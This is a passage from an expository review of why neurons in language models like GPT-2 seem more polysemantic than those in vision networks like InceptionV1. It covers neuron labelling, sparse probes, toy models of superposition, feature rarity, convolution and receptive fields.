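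Most of the errors were harder to repair. In these cases, the neuron activated on text that was unrelated to the label but had a coherent theme of its own, as one would expect from a polysemantic neuron. Vague wording added to the problem. More than 30% of all the GPT-2 labels contain the phrase "related to", and it's unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers toppings, Italian food in general, or both.

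Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 uses the labelled neurons as their labels suggest. For example, if a neuron represents the year, replacing its activation on the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with its activation on "The year after 2000 is" should make GPT-2 answer 2001. The researchers ran tests like this on tasks about numbers, verbs, places and a few other concepts. Since one neuron might have little influence, they replaced the activations of whole groups at once, starting with the neurons whose labels for the concept had the highest scores.

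On most tasks, these neurons had no more effect than neurons picked at random. Those with labels about numbers had more effect than random neurons, but far less than neurons chosen by directly measuring which ones were active on the relevant tokens. With that direct method, the top 20% of neurons in the first layer accounted for 80% of the layer's effect, but that is still 1,280 neurons. Exchanging a single neuron did not change GPT-2's answer as predicted in any task.

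The result is strong evidence against using these labels to decide which neurons to edit. It is weaker evidence about whether the neurons are interpretable, because a neuron can respond to exactly one thing and still be one of hundreds that contribute to an answer.

### Shared neurons and dedicated neurons

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Mor Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as a memory whose input weights detect certain patterns in the text and whose output vector makes certain next words more likely. They found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron among those they examined in a small language model. This suggests that a one-phrase label will often be incomplete, but it doesn't directly measure polysemanticity, because a neuron's patterns may be related.

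*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) started with features and searched for the neurons that respond to them, rather than starting with neurons and looking for their meaning. It used sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that predict whether a feature is present from the activations of at most k neurons in a layer. When k is 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best indicates the feature. If one neuron predicts the feature poorly but several together predict it well, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a combination of simpler features that each have their own neuron. The study probed for more than 100 features in seven language models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

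Researchers searched the early layers of language models for neurons that recognise 21 compound terms, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their separate words. Many single neurons seemed to detect a term almost perfectly, activating on the whole term but not on other pairs containing one of its words. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

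One neuron in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and to many other word sequences. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those 20 examples would have thought the neuron responded mainly to a few German words.

The mixtures are still useful to the model. Three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security", and each also responds to many other phrases, which differ from neuron to neuron. Adding the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed. Phrases suit this arrangement because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token, so two of these features are never active at the same position.

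Gurnee and colleagues also found indirect evidence in the weights. In an idealised model, recognising many phrases with few neurons requires large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive unless several inputs activate it together. The first quarter of layers in the Pythia models showed this combination much more than the rest.

In the middle layers, by contrast, single neurons appeared to track the kind of text a token belongs to, such as French or Python code. The researchers looked most closely at neurons for French, US patent documents and the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron activated on it only in Go code. When the researchers fixed the French neuron in the smallest model at zero, the model's loss on French text rose by 8%, while its loss on other text barely changed. In the largest model, removing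 one such neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%, so a neuron that responds to one kind of text does not necessarily have much effect on the model's performance.

Among early findings in language models, these context neurons are the closest match to InceptionV1's curve detectors, but the evidence for them is thinner. The researchers measured what each neuron responds to and what happens without it, but they did not rebuild the circuit that produces the response. They also stress how hard it is to rule out a rare second meaning. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, yet titles made up less than half of its raw activation count. The rest came from section headings, which are closely related to titles but were too rare in the test data to affect the score.

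The probes search for the best neuron for a chosen feature, so they can't measure what share of neurons respond to only one feature. Early layers scored best in GPT-2, but in the Pythia probing results, early layers had the neurons most heavily shared among features. The models differ, but the difference in tests may account for much of this conflict. An early neuron's strongest responses often come from a few particular words, which are easy to name and predict. Half of the scoring excerpts were drawn from those responses, so a label could score well without covering the many weaker responses that Gurnee and colleagues found.

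## Explanation from data: language has rarer features

A language model benefits from recognising the phrase "prime factors", but it may process a great deal of text before the phrase appears. According to the data explanation, language has many useful features this rare, images have fewer, and rare features can share neurons with little interference.

Elhage and colleagues start from three assumptions about real data: most features are absent most of the time, there are more useful features than neurons, and some features reduce a network's loss much more than others. Their best example from language is people. Language models store information about individuals of modest prominence, including several who wrote the paper, who presumably come up in far fewer than one token in a million. There are probably more such people than a model has neurons. By contrast, edges and curves occur in most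 photographs, so a second feature on the same neuron would often interfere with them.

Training also favors rarer features in language models than in InceptionV1. InceptionV1 learned from about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. A feature specific to one class is present in roughly one photograph in 1,000, and a feature found in one photograph in a million would have appeared about once in the training set. A phrase that makes up one token in a million appears thousands of times in several billion tokens of text, so a language model can learn it, and doing so improves its next-word predictions.

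### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case in *Toy Models* has two features and a single hidden number. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. When present, it has a strength drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The network compresses the two strengths, x₁ and x₂, into the hidden number h and is trained to recover both from h. The loss is the average sum of the two squared errors. Elhage and colleagues compared losses while varying how much the second feature mattered. If the two features matter equally, the losses can be compared by hand.

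Suppose first that the network keeps only x₁. It recovers x₁ perfectly, and its best guess for x₂ is always the average, p/2. The loss is then the variance of x₂:

loss (keep one) = p/3 − p²/4.

Alternatively, the network can store the features in opposite directions, with h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only the first feature is present, with strength 0.8, then h is 0.8 and the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. If only the second is present, h is −0.8 and the outputs are 0 and 0.8, also correct. Errors occur only when both are present. With strengths of 0.8 and 0.3, h is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two strengths. The square of the smaller of two such random strengths averages 1/6. There are two outputs, and both features are present with probability p², so

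loss (share) = 2 × p² × 1/6 = p²/3.

Sharing gives the lower loss when p is below 4/7, or about 0.57.

| Probability p | Loss if the network keeps one feature | Loss if the features share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0975 | 0.2700 |
| 0.5 | 0.1042 | 0.0833 |
| 0.01 | 0.003308 | 0.000033 |

Suppose each feature occurs independently with probability p. Dropping a feature causes loss whenever that feature occurs, but having two features share causes loss only when both occur together, which has probability p². As features become rarer, p² shrinks much faster than p, so at p = 0.01 sharing removes 99% of the loss.

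This result depends on ReLU. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, that a purely linear readout of two features from one dimension leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. With ReLU, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

Tom McGrath of DeepMind, in a comment published with *Toy Models*, found another way the network can use the hidden number. When both features are common and important, it may give them similar weights in the same direction, so that it can't tell them apart. For two equally important features, this gives the same loss as keeping only one, so the threshold of 4/7 still holds.

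Importance also affects the threshold. If errors on the second feature count only a tenth as much as errors on the first, the same arrangement beats dropping the second feature only when p is below 0.16. A network with too many features can therefore ignore the least useful ones instead of storing them all. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes this choice as allocating a limited budget. Each feature receives a capacity between 0 and 1, and the total can't exceed the number of dimensions. Two features stored in opposite directions each have a capacity of one half. In the paper's toy model, many features received either a full dimension or nothing, depending on their importance.

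With many features, the potential saving is much larger. Elhage and colleagues adapt a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. For n features of density p, the number of dimensions needed grows at least in proportion to

n × p × ln(1/p).

When density falls from one in ten to one in a million, this minimum falls by a factor of nearly 17,000. It is only a lower bound, and Elhage and colleagues hope that such extreme packing is an artefact of the proof. But in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) calculated how far an ideal code could compress the features, and found that the trained toy networks came close to this limit, apart from some plateaus where they settled on a less efficient arrangement. For features carrying many bits of information, the limit is about p dimensions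 per feature.

### From storage to neurons

These calculations concern how a layer stores features. The hidden layer in this model has no activation function, so, like a transformer's residual stream, it has no privileged basis. Features can overlap in such a layer without giving any particular neuron several meanings. For example, the residual stream of GPT-2 small represents about 50,000 possible tokens using vectors of 768 numbers.

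MLP neurons can store features, but their nonlinearity also lets them compute new ones. To study this, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each of its inputs. ReLU neurons can do this exactly, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but that takes two neurons per feature. The network had 100 features, which could be positive or negative, and only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 absolute values this way. Each feature was 0.8 times as important as the one before.

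The researchers trained networks at different feature densities. When features were present all the time or 30% of the time, each neuron handled one feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly polysemantic. At 3%, a small number of neurons each handled many of the less important features. The number of polysemantic neurons kept growing as density fell, until at 0.1% all 40 were highly polysemantic. The number of features and neurons stayed the same, so rarity alone produced the change.

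One of the arrangements they found shows how a neuron can compute with two features. The neuron has an input weight of 2 for the first feature and −½ for the second, and output weights of ½ and 2. If the first feature is 1 and the second is absent, the neuron's activation is 2. It adds 1 to the first output, which is right, and 4 to the second, which should be 0. If the first feature is absent and the second is −1, the activation is ½. The neuron then adds 1 to the second output, which is right, and only ¼ to the first. The interference is therefore much larger in the second output. Another neuron corrects this by pushing the second output far below zero whenever the first feature is positive, and the final ReLU turns the result into 0. The correction also suppresses the second feature when both are present, which matters little if they seldom occur together.

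Many neurons in the absolute-value networks had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations would come from its main feature, and the other features would show up only in weaker activations. Elhage and colleagues note that this resembles language model neurons that seem to respond to one feature in their top examples but turn out to respond to others too. The same pattern could just as easily occur in an image network, where researchers have also relied heavily on top examples.

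The experiment shows that rarity can cause polysemantic neurons, but not how rare a feature must be before a real network shares its neuron. The densities at which sharing began depend on the number of neurons, the importance of each feature and the choice of function. Real features also depend on one another, and a real layer computes functions of several features at once. Theory suggests that sharing is harder in a layer that computes than in one that only stores, according to Shi and colleagues. For certain families of logical tasks on sparse inputs, a network that can compute every task in the family must be wider than a layer that only stores the answers.

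The width a layer needs also depends on how its features are read back. For a single linear map to recover every combination of active features, the width must grow almost with the square of the number active at once. With methods that search for the sparsest explanation of the activations, it only needs to grow in proportion to that number, up to a logarithmic factor. A trained network can't run such a search between layers, so how easily its features can share neurons depends on how many are active together, as well as on how rare each one is.

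### Why depth is a poor guide to rarity

Elhage and colleagues support their account with two observations about real networks. First, the fraction of polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1 rises with depth. They suggest that later layers detect higher-level features, which are rarer. For example, a floppy ear is less common than an edge. Second, neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often "extremely polysemantic". That layer may, among other things, work out which meaning a token has, such as whether "die" is an English verb or a German article. A feature like "die" in Afrikaans would be very rare, so the toy model predicts a lot of neuron sharing.

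Neither observation includes a count. The first agrees with *Feature Visualization*'s report on InceptionV1's later layers, but in the scene-trained AlexNet, raters found a larger share of units interpretable in the last layer than in the first. The two findings may be compatible, because a neuron with one strong meaning and several weak ones would seem interpretable in a test based only on its strongest responses. Still, the evidence that polysemanticity rises with depth comes from researchers' experience of one network, and the most systematic ratings of another network suggest the opposite.

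Later layers in an image network also differ in more than the rarity of their features. They receive information from a larger part of the picture and can combine simpler features in more ways, so they may have more features to represent as well as rarer ones. Either could lead features to share neurons.

The trend seems to be reversed in language models. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons shared by many features in the early layers, and neurons apparently dedicated to one feature, such as French, in the middle layers. If abstract features were always rarer, the middle layers should have been more polysemantic than the early ones.

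The most likely explanation is that abstract features in text are often common. "This text is French" is a more abstract property than "this token completes the phrase 'social security'", but it holds for every token on a French page. If 1% of the training text is French, that feature has a density of 1%, which makes it a thousand times more common than a phrase that ends at one token in 100,000. If this explanation is right, early image layers and middle language layers both have cleaner neurons because they deal with relatively common features.

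This saves the data explanation but makes it harder to test. If researchers decide how rare a layer's features are only after seeing how interpretable its neurons look, they can explain a trend in either direction. To test it fairly, they would need to first measure how often each feature occurs, and then check whether the common features in a given layer are the ones with their own neurons.

Even then, they would have to separate density from importance. A neuron for French helps the model at every token of a French document, so the model may have one because it is useful. The toy networks gave dedicated neurons to the most important features first, even though all the features were equally common.

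Features also differ in how often they occur together. The loss of p²/3 assumes that the two features are independent. If they never occur together, they can share a dimension without any loss, even when each is present half the time. This is consistent with two-word phrases sharing neurons, since the phrases never coincide. But French prose and Go code almost never coincide either, and Gurnee and colleagues found separate neurons for the two, so networks evidently don't always share neurons when they could. Those layers may have had spare neurons, or later computations may need the features to stay separate.

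### How common features are in images and text

The comparison between edges and names uses mismatched units. Most photographs contain edges, but a convolutional channel has a separate activation at each position, and two features interfere only if they occur at the same position. Image features are also sparse by that measure, since most positions contain no horizontal edge or curve, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge. The curve detector 3b:379 is active in only 11% of cases. The data explanation therefore depends on language features being much sparser.

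The most direct comparison comes from *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a set of tools for studying vision transformers. They trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, a model that learns to match images with text. The version they used splits each image into about 50 square patches and keeps a vector for each, much as a language model keeps one for each token. The autoencoders needed more than 500 active features per patch to reconstruct these vectors as accurately as similar autoencoders reconstruct those of a language model. Autoencoders for GPT-2 small use between 12 and 74 per token.

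The CLIP autoencoders had a dictionary of 49,152 features, so with 500 active at a time, the average feature was active on about 1% of patches. In a dictionary of the same size, 12 to 74 active features would put that average between 0.02% and 0.15%. The data explanation predicts a difference in this direction.

Joseph and colleagues give four possible reasons for the gap and leave the question open:

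- Images may carry more information in each vector, and may lack the long tail of rare items found in language.
- A patch may simply contain more than a token. GPT-2 processes up to 1,024 tokens at once, about 20 times the number of patches, and dividing 500 by 20 gives a more language-like 25.
- Vision transformers also keep a special vector that summarises the whole image, and its statistics differ from those of the patches.
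- Researchers developed the training methods for language models, and methods designed for images might produce sparser features.

The adjustment for patch size is useful for comparing whole inputs but less relevant to superposition. Features interfere within a vector, so interference depends on how many are active in that vector, regardless of how much of the image it covers. CLIP's large patches do make the result harder to apply to InceptionV1. At each position, a channel in an early InceptionV1 layer responds to only a small area, which probably contains fewer features than a CLIP patch.

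The last possibility is a more serious problem, because the number of active features depends partly on how researchers train the autoencoder. When Joseph and colleagues limited their autoencoders to 64 or 128 active features, some of the learned features were still polysemantic. They take this as a sign that images may need more active features, but it could also mean that the autoencoders hadn't found the right ones.

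An average also gives little information about the rarest features, which matter most to the argument. Language also has some very common features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) notes that several studies of language models have found autoencoder features active on more than 10%, or even more than 50%, of tokens. Some of these common features track a token's position in the text. The feature densities in images and language therefore overlap, and the data explanation holds only if language has a longer tail of rare features that are still worth learning.

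Elhage and colleagues list measuring feature density and importance in real models as an open question, though these two properties matter most if their toy models are right. The comparison of CLIP with GPT-2 small is a start, but both models are transformers, and it doesn't cover individual neurons. There seems to be no equivalent comparison for InceptionV1 and GPT-2 XL.

High density doesn't always favour clean neurons either. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks to recover 512 features from an input of only 64 numbers. Once each feature was present more than an eighth of the time, a typical input contained more active features than it had numbers, and the neurons became more polysemantic. In the simpler toy models, common features lead to clean neurons because the network can drop the features that don't fit, but in this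 experiment the compressed input had already mixed all the features together. CLIP's patch vectors have 768 numbers and more than 500 active features, so they may be close to the same limit.

### Sharing without scarcity

The data explanation assumes that networks share neurons because they have too few. Several other accounts predict polysemantic neurons even when there are plenty.

The simplest explanation for polysemantic neurons is chance. Before training, a network's weights are random, so some neurons will happen to respond slightly to two unrelated features, and training may strengthen both connections. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues showed mathematically that such collisions can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are more neurons than features. By a rough calculation, if each of 512 features settled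 on one of 1,024 neurons at random, about 39% of the features would share a neuron with another. With ten neurons for every feature, nearly 10% still would.

Jermyn and colleagues tested networks of this size, with 1,024 neurons for 512 features, each present in one input in 64. They tested the features one at a time and counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature produced more than 99.9% of its total response. Networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. In the network with the highest learning rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features.

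The monosemantic neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron inactive until its input is fairly strong. Networks that started training with negative biases became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, with slightly lower loss. All these networks had the same data and number of neurons, so the differences came from how training began and proceeded. Networks trained to compute absolute values also had lower loss when they were more monosemantic.

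This is strong evidence that polysemantic neurons need not help a network. It is less informative about GPT-2, which almost certainly doesn't have two neurons for every useful feature. Jermyn and colleagues also found that adding neurons made their networks more monosemantic, as the scarcity account predicts.

Marshall and Kirchner propose that noise makes networks more likely to share neurons among features. Their example is dropout, a training method that randomly switches off a fraction D of the neurons in each layer. If a feature depends on one neuron, the network loses the feature whenever that neuron is off. A code without redundancy keeps only (1 − D)ᴺ of its capacity after N layers, which is about 35% for ten layers with 10% dropout. A code that spreads each feature over several neurons can correct the errors and keep about 1 − D, or 90%. Each neuron then helps represent several features,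 even if the layer has enough neurons for all of them.

To look for redundancy in trained networks, Marshall and Kirchner measured how much a layer's activations vary along each of their main directions. The code is redundant if a few directions account for most of the variation, while a slow decline from one direction to the next means the layer is using more of its capacity. In an image network trained without dropout, the variation declined slowly in the middle layers and faster at the beginning and end. In a large language model, it declined slowly at every depth.

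We would expect this if language models have more features to fit in. But the two networks differed in architecture and training task as well as in data, and the measurement doesn't show whether individual neurons are interpretable. Rotating a layer's activations leaves the amount of variation along the main directions unchanged, even though it can make every neuron that responded to a single feature respond to several.

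Rotation could also explain polysemantic neurons without requiring features to overlap. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, draw on theory showing that, under certain assumptions, a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the underlying features up to a linear transformation. The features are then present as directions, but these directions need not line up with neurons. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that a rotation can make neurons polysemantic while the features remain at right angles to one another. In earlier work on convolutional networks, Klindt and colleagues found that combinations of neurons were on average easier to interpret than single neurons. The 2025 paper's theory applies to both images and language, so a difference between the two would have to come from something that ties features to neurons more firmly in one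 network than in the other, such as the activation function.

The accounts based on chance and noise have the same difficulty. Both predict polysemantic neurons in any network, and neither explains why GPT-2 has more of them than InceptionV1 unless the two differ in their starting weights, their exposure to noise or the number of features per neuron. An explanation based on the number of features still depends on the data, but not on how rare the features are. If 10,000 features were assigned at random to 1,024 neurons, almost every feature would share a neuron, however common the features were. Language models could therefore have more polysemantic neurons simply because language has more features worth learning.

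## Explanation from convolution: shared weights and spatial structure

InceptionV1 consists mostly of convolutions and GPT-2 doesn't, so perhaps convolution itself makes neurons simpler. This claim combines four properties of image networks: their filters use the same weights at every position, early filters receive input from only a small patch, objects in different places activate different positions in a layer, and many filters are rotated or recoloured copies of one another. But a transformer also uses the same weights at every position, and the rotated and recoloured copies come more from the nature of photographs than from convolution.

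### The same weights at every position

A convolutional network applies each filter across the whole image, so the filter has to detect something useful in many places, such as an edge. People tend to have names for patterns like that. But a language model's MLP layer also applies the same weights at every token.

The two calculations are almost identical. If a filter is one position wide, the only offset in its patch is zero, and the formula for its value at position p reduces to

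h(p) = ReLU( b + Σ w(c) · a(p, c) ).

If p is a token, c is an entry in that token's vector, and GELU replaces ReLU, the same formula describes a hidden unit of GPT-2. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, describes the MLP layer as "two convolutions with kernel size 1", one for the hidden units and one for the output. *SqueezeBERT* (2020) makes the same point about the layers that prepare the inputs to attention.

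InceptionV1 also has filters one position wide. In Szegedy and colleagues' specification, these make up all 64 filters in the second layer, 64 of the 256 channels in layer 3a and 128 of the 480 in layer 3b. Some units in the second layer are recognisable edge detectors that respond whichever side of the edge is dark. Convolutional vision networks and language model MLPs both share weights across positions, so weight sharing alone can't explain the gap in interpretability.

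Weight sharing reduces the number of neurons researchers have to study. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) point out in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* that the first layer of a fully connected image network learns the same few edge detectors repeatedly at different positions. A convolutional network has one neuron for each feature instead of tens of thousands of shifted copies, a reduction they consider essential to studying InceptionV1 systematically. Language models have the same advantage, since one neuron for French serves every position in the text.

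Weight sharing might still make image neurons more interpretable. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2025) trained locally connected image networks, which had the same number of units and the same filter sizes as a convolutional network but learned separate weights at each position. These networks classified 36.9% of test images correctly, compared with 43.2% for the convolutional networks.

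Units in the locally connected networks still had preferences. Neighbouring units in the first layer preferred unrelated orientations, and units in the last layer that preferred faces, tools or scenes were intermixed. This is weak evidence that the units were interpretable, because the orientation test gives each unit the angle that activates it most, even if the unit barely distinguishes between angles or also responds to something else. Running Network Dissection on both locally connected and convolutional networks would be more informative. If equal shares of their units matched a concept and the networks detected similar numbers of concepts, weight sharing would have little to do with whether neurons are interpretable, even in vision.

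Lu and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty that pushed neighbouring units towards similar weights. These networks developed their most varied detectors in the centre of each layer, and shifting all the training images by 30 pixels moved that region too. Different parts of an image can evidently benefit from different detectors. A shared filter has to compromise between them, which it could do by detecting something simple or by detecting several different things.

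*Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020) compared convolutional, locally connected and fully connected networks on three datasets. Limiting each neuron's input to a small patch improved accuracy much more than sharing weights across patches did. The study did not examine individual neurons, but its results make local connections a better candidate than weight sharing for explaining whatever convolution contributes to interpretability.

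### Small patches in the early layers

A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect its value. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives a formula for its width in pixels:

r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · (s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁).

Here kₗ is the width of the filter or pooling window at step l, and sᵢ is the stride, the number of positions the window at step i moves between outputs. InceptionV1's first filters are 7 pixels wide and have a stride of 2. The next step takes the largest value in each window of three positions. These positions are 2 pixels apart, so the two after the first widen the receptive field to 7 + 2 × 2 = 11 pixels.

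The table applies the formula to Szegedy and colleagues' specification. Layers 3a onwards have several parallel branches, and the figures are for the widest.

| Layer of InceptionV1 | Receptive field (pixels) | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 × 7 | 0.1% |
| Second | 11 × 11 | 0.2% |
| Third | 19 × 19 | 0.7% |
| 3a (fourth) | 59 × 59 | 7% |
| 3b (fifth) | 91 × 91 | 17% |
| 4a | 171 × 171 | 58% |
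| 4b | whole image | 100% |

These are upper limits. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that a pixel's influence on a neuron falls off from the centre of the receptive field roughly along a bell curve, so the pixels with much influence fill only a fraction of the field. The hand-made catalogue of InceptionV1 stops at layer 3b. *Feature Visualization* describes the textures that activate neurons in that layer as "still very local".

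GPT-2 has no such early stage. Its first MLP layer comes after an attention step, which can bring in information from any earlier token. *Softmax Linear Units* reports early neurons that depend on this context, in models trained with a modified activation function. One responds to "ing" when it completes "Trending". Three others respond to the word "die", one in German, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans, and only the surrounding words show which language it is. A comparable neuron in InceptionV1's first layer would detect a vertical edge only in photographs of dogs, but its input is 7 pixels wide, too small to show whether there is a dog.

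A filter that sees only a small patch should therefore have fewer features to combine. If that is why image neurons are cleaner, neurons should become more polysemantic as receptive fields grow. Reports of polysemantic neurons from InceptionV1's layer 4d onwards fit this prediction, but the human ratings of AlexNet don't, because they were highest in the last layer. Patch size also can't explain why the middle layers of language models seem to have cleaner neurons than the early ones, because attention can reach all the preceding text in every layer.

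Looking only at nearby input doesn't guarantee few features either. The heavily shared neurons in those early layers respond to two-word phrases, which need only a word or so of context. GPT-2 has about 50,000 possible tokens, which make 2.5 billion possible pairs. Even if only a tiny fraction of these are useful, they far outnumber the neurons in a layer. Locality limits the variety of features in images because neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, a regularity that text lacks. Most 7-pixel patches are therefore nearly uniform or contain a simple edge.

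One could test this by training a language model whose early attention layers reach back only one or two tokens. If its early neurons' responses were as mixed as those in an ordinary model, a wide receptive field couldn't be the main cause.

### Separate objects at separate positions

A photograph of a street may contain a cat and a car, but they seldom occupy the same spot. A convolutional layer has separate channel values at each position, so features of the cat and the car don't have to share the same channels at the same position.

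Suppose a layer has a 14-by-14 grid, or 196 positions, and a photograph contains 20 features, each present at 10 positions chosen at random. If the layer had to describe the photograph with a single vector, all 20 features would be active in it, giving 190 pairs that could interfere. On the grid, an average position has 20 × 10/196, or about one, active feature and 190 × (10/196)², or about 0.5, pairs that could interfere. In real photographs, features of the same object, such as a cat's ears and whiskers, are close together, so they would overlap more than this, and features of different objects would overlap less.

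The toy models suggest that this layout makes neurons less clean. Suppose a feature occurs in 10% of photographs and covers 5% of the positions in each of those. Its density is 10% if the layer has one vector per photograph, but 0.5% if it has one per position. In the two-feature model, storing both features in one dimension instead of dropping one removes 89% of the loss at 10% density and 99.5% at 0.5% density. Spreading features across positions makes interference rarer, so sharing neurons adds less loss. InceptionV1 may have a neuron that responds to both cat faces and car fronts because the two almost never appear in the same place.

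Spatial layout could still favour interpretable neurons if a single vector would otherwise have to represent too many features at once. In Jermyn and colleagues' toy networks, neurons became more polysemantic once the input had more active features than dimensions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) offers some evidence from image networks. Neurons whose activity more closely followed the average activity of the other neurons scored significantly lower on an interpretability index. The proposed reason is that a neuron often active alongside others has to help represent more combinations. However, this is a correlation between neurons, and the study did not vary the layout. A neuron might also follow the average because it responds to any busy image, which would make it hard to label for a different reason.

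Text is also spread across positions, because each token has its own vector. The argument therefore requires image positions to have fewer active features than tokens, and Joseph and colleagues' comparison of CLIP with GPT-2 small suggests the opposite. However, CLIP's patches are large and its attention steps mix information between them, so InceptionV1 may have far fewer active features per position than CLIP. If sparse autoencoders also found more active features at a position in InceptionV1 than at a token in GPT-2, this part of the convolution explanation would fail.

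### Families of similar detectors

Convolution builds one symmetry into a network. If one shifts a photograph, each channel's activations shift with it, apart from small effects of borders and strides. Mathematicians call such a function equivariant, which they write as

f(g · x) = g · f(x),

where x is the input, g is the shift and f is the function that computes the activations.

Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 had learned other symmetries that its designers did not build in. With the curve detectors, for example, g rotates the image on the left of the equation and reorders the neurons on the right. The researchers found several kinds of family:

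- Rotated copies of edge, line and curve detectors are common in early layers.
- Circle detectors come in many sizes, with small circles in early layers and large ones in later layers.
- Some neurons detect one hue surrounded by its opposite, with versions for different hues, up to the seventh or eighth layer.
- In the middle layers, mirror-image pairs become common, such as detectors for dog snouts that point left and right.

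The connections between neurons have the same symmetry. A high-low frequency detector has positive weights from neurons that detect fine detail on one side of its patch and from neurons that detect smooth areas on the other. The next member of the family has the same pattern of weights, rotated. Someone who understands one member can therefore predict the others, and Elhage and colleagues say this can make circuits in vision models up to 50 times simpler to understand.

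These families probably come from the images. Photographs contain edges at every angle, and fully connected image networks also learn edge detectors at many orientations and scales. Convolution only removes the need to learn a separate copy of each detector at every position.

Families help people recognise neurons without making the neurons more selective. A unit that might be hard to interpret on its own is easy to identify as the missing orientation in a row of curve detectors. This may have made researchers more confident about InceptionV1 than if they had studied its units one at a time. It can't explain the AlexNet results, because raters judged each unit on its own and still found most units in the last convolutional layer interpretable. Network Dissection's automatic scores don't use families either.

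To test whether the families are real, Olah and colleagues trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1 in which half of the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half had to respond equally to every rotation. The network's accuracy was "abysmal" because the researchers did not try to tune it, but it learned counterparts of InceptionV1's detectors for curves, object boundaries, parting fur and sharp curves that stick out. This supports the claim that InceptionV1's curve detectors are variations on one feature. However, the researchers matched the features by eye and did not count how many neurons in either network were monosemantic.

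The natural families are also imperfect. Some are missing rotated copies, and one member may have slightly different connections from the rest. For some of their diagrams, Olah and colleagues deliberately chose neurons with clean weights and even spacing.

Language models may also have families of related neurons. Elhage and colleagues noticed that many early MLP neurons respond to a particular token in a particular language, as the three "die" neurons do. One could arrange these neurons in a grid, with tokens along one side and languages along the other. They suggest that this might be a kind of equivariance to language, but did not investigate it in detail.

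The comparison with rotation is loose. Rotating a curve changes only its orientation, but moving from German to Dutch changes the meaning of "die" from "the" to "that" or "who". Comparing the neurons' weights would be a better test. If the family is real, the neuron for "die" in Dutch should combine the token weights of the German "die" neuron with the language weights of other Dutch neurons. If that pattern held throughout the grid, language neurons would be easier to label as a group. If the weights had nothing in common, the family would be only a convenient way to sort labels.

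### Convolutional networks trained on text

If convolution makes neurons simple, a convolutional network trained on text should have simple neurons too. Na, Choe and colleagues (2019) studied such networks in *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs*. The networks processed text one character at a time. Some classified news articles, reviews or encyclopedia entries, and others translated English into German, French or Czech.

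For each channel, the researchers averaged the activation over all positions in a sentence and found the ten sentences with the highest averages. They split these into phrases, words and parts of words, then repeated each piece until it filled a sentence of average length, as in "the ball the ball the ball". The three pieces that activated the channel most became its labels. One channel's labels were "legal", "law" and "legislative", and another's were "sure", "know" and "aware".

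Na and colleagues counted a channel as interpretable if such a repeated candidate could activate it at least as strongly as its top natural sentences. By this test, more than 90% of channels were interpretable in every layer and on every dataset. This is far above any figure for GPT-2, but the test is very easy to pass. Suppose a channel's activation is 1 on the words "law" and "goat" and 0 on everything else. Its average activation is 0.05 on a natural 20-word sentence that contains "law" once, but 1 on "law" repeated 20 times. The channel therefore passes, even though it has two unrelated meanings. Na and colleagues also didn't test a transformer in the same way, so we don't know whether GPT-2 would reach 90% too.

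The first layers had more labels for single words or parts of words, and fewer for phrases, than later layers did, because each filter's patch covered too few characters for long phrases. In the translation networks, this mix of labels changed over the first few layers and then stayed nearly the same. Small receptive fields thus limit what early neurons can detect in text as well as in images, though the study doesn't show whether they also make neurons less polysemantic.

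Even with convolution, the data still influenced which concepts had channels. Na and colleagues note that a language has far more words and phrases than a layer has channels, so many will have no channel of their own. In the last layer of the news classifier, the number of channels labelled with a concept had a correlation of 0.73 with how often the concept occurred, and 0.49 with how much it helped the network classify articles. The labelling method somewhat exaggerates the effect of frequency, since a common word is more likely to appear in a channel's top ten sentences and so become a candidate label.

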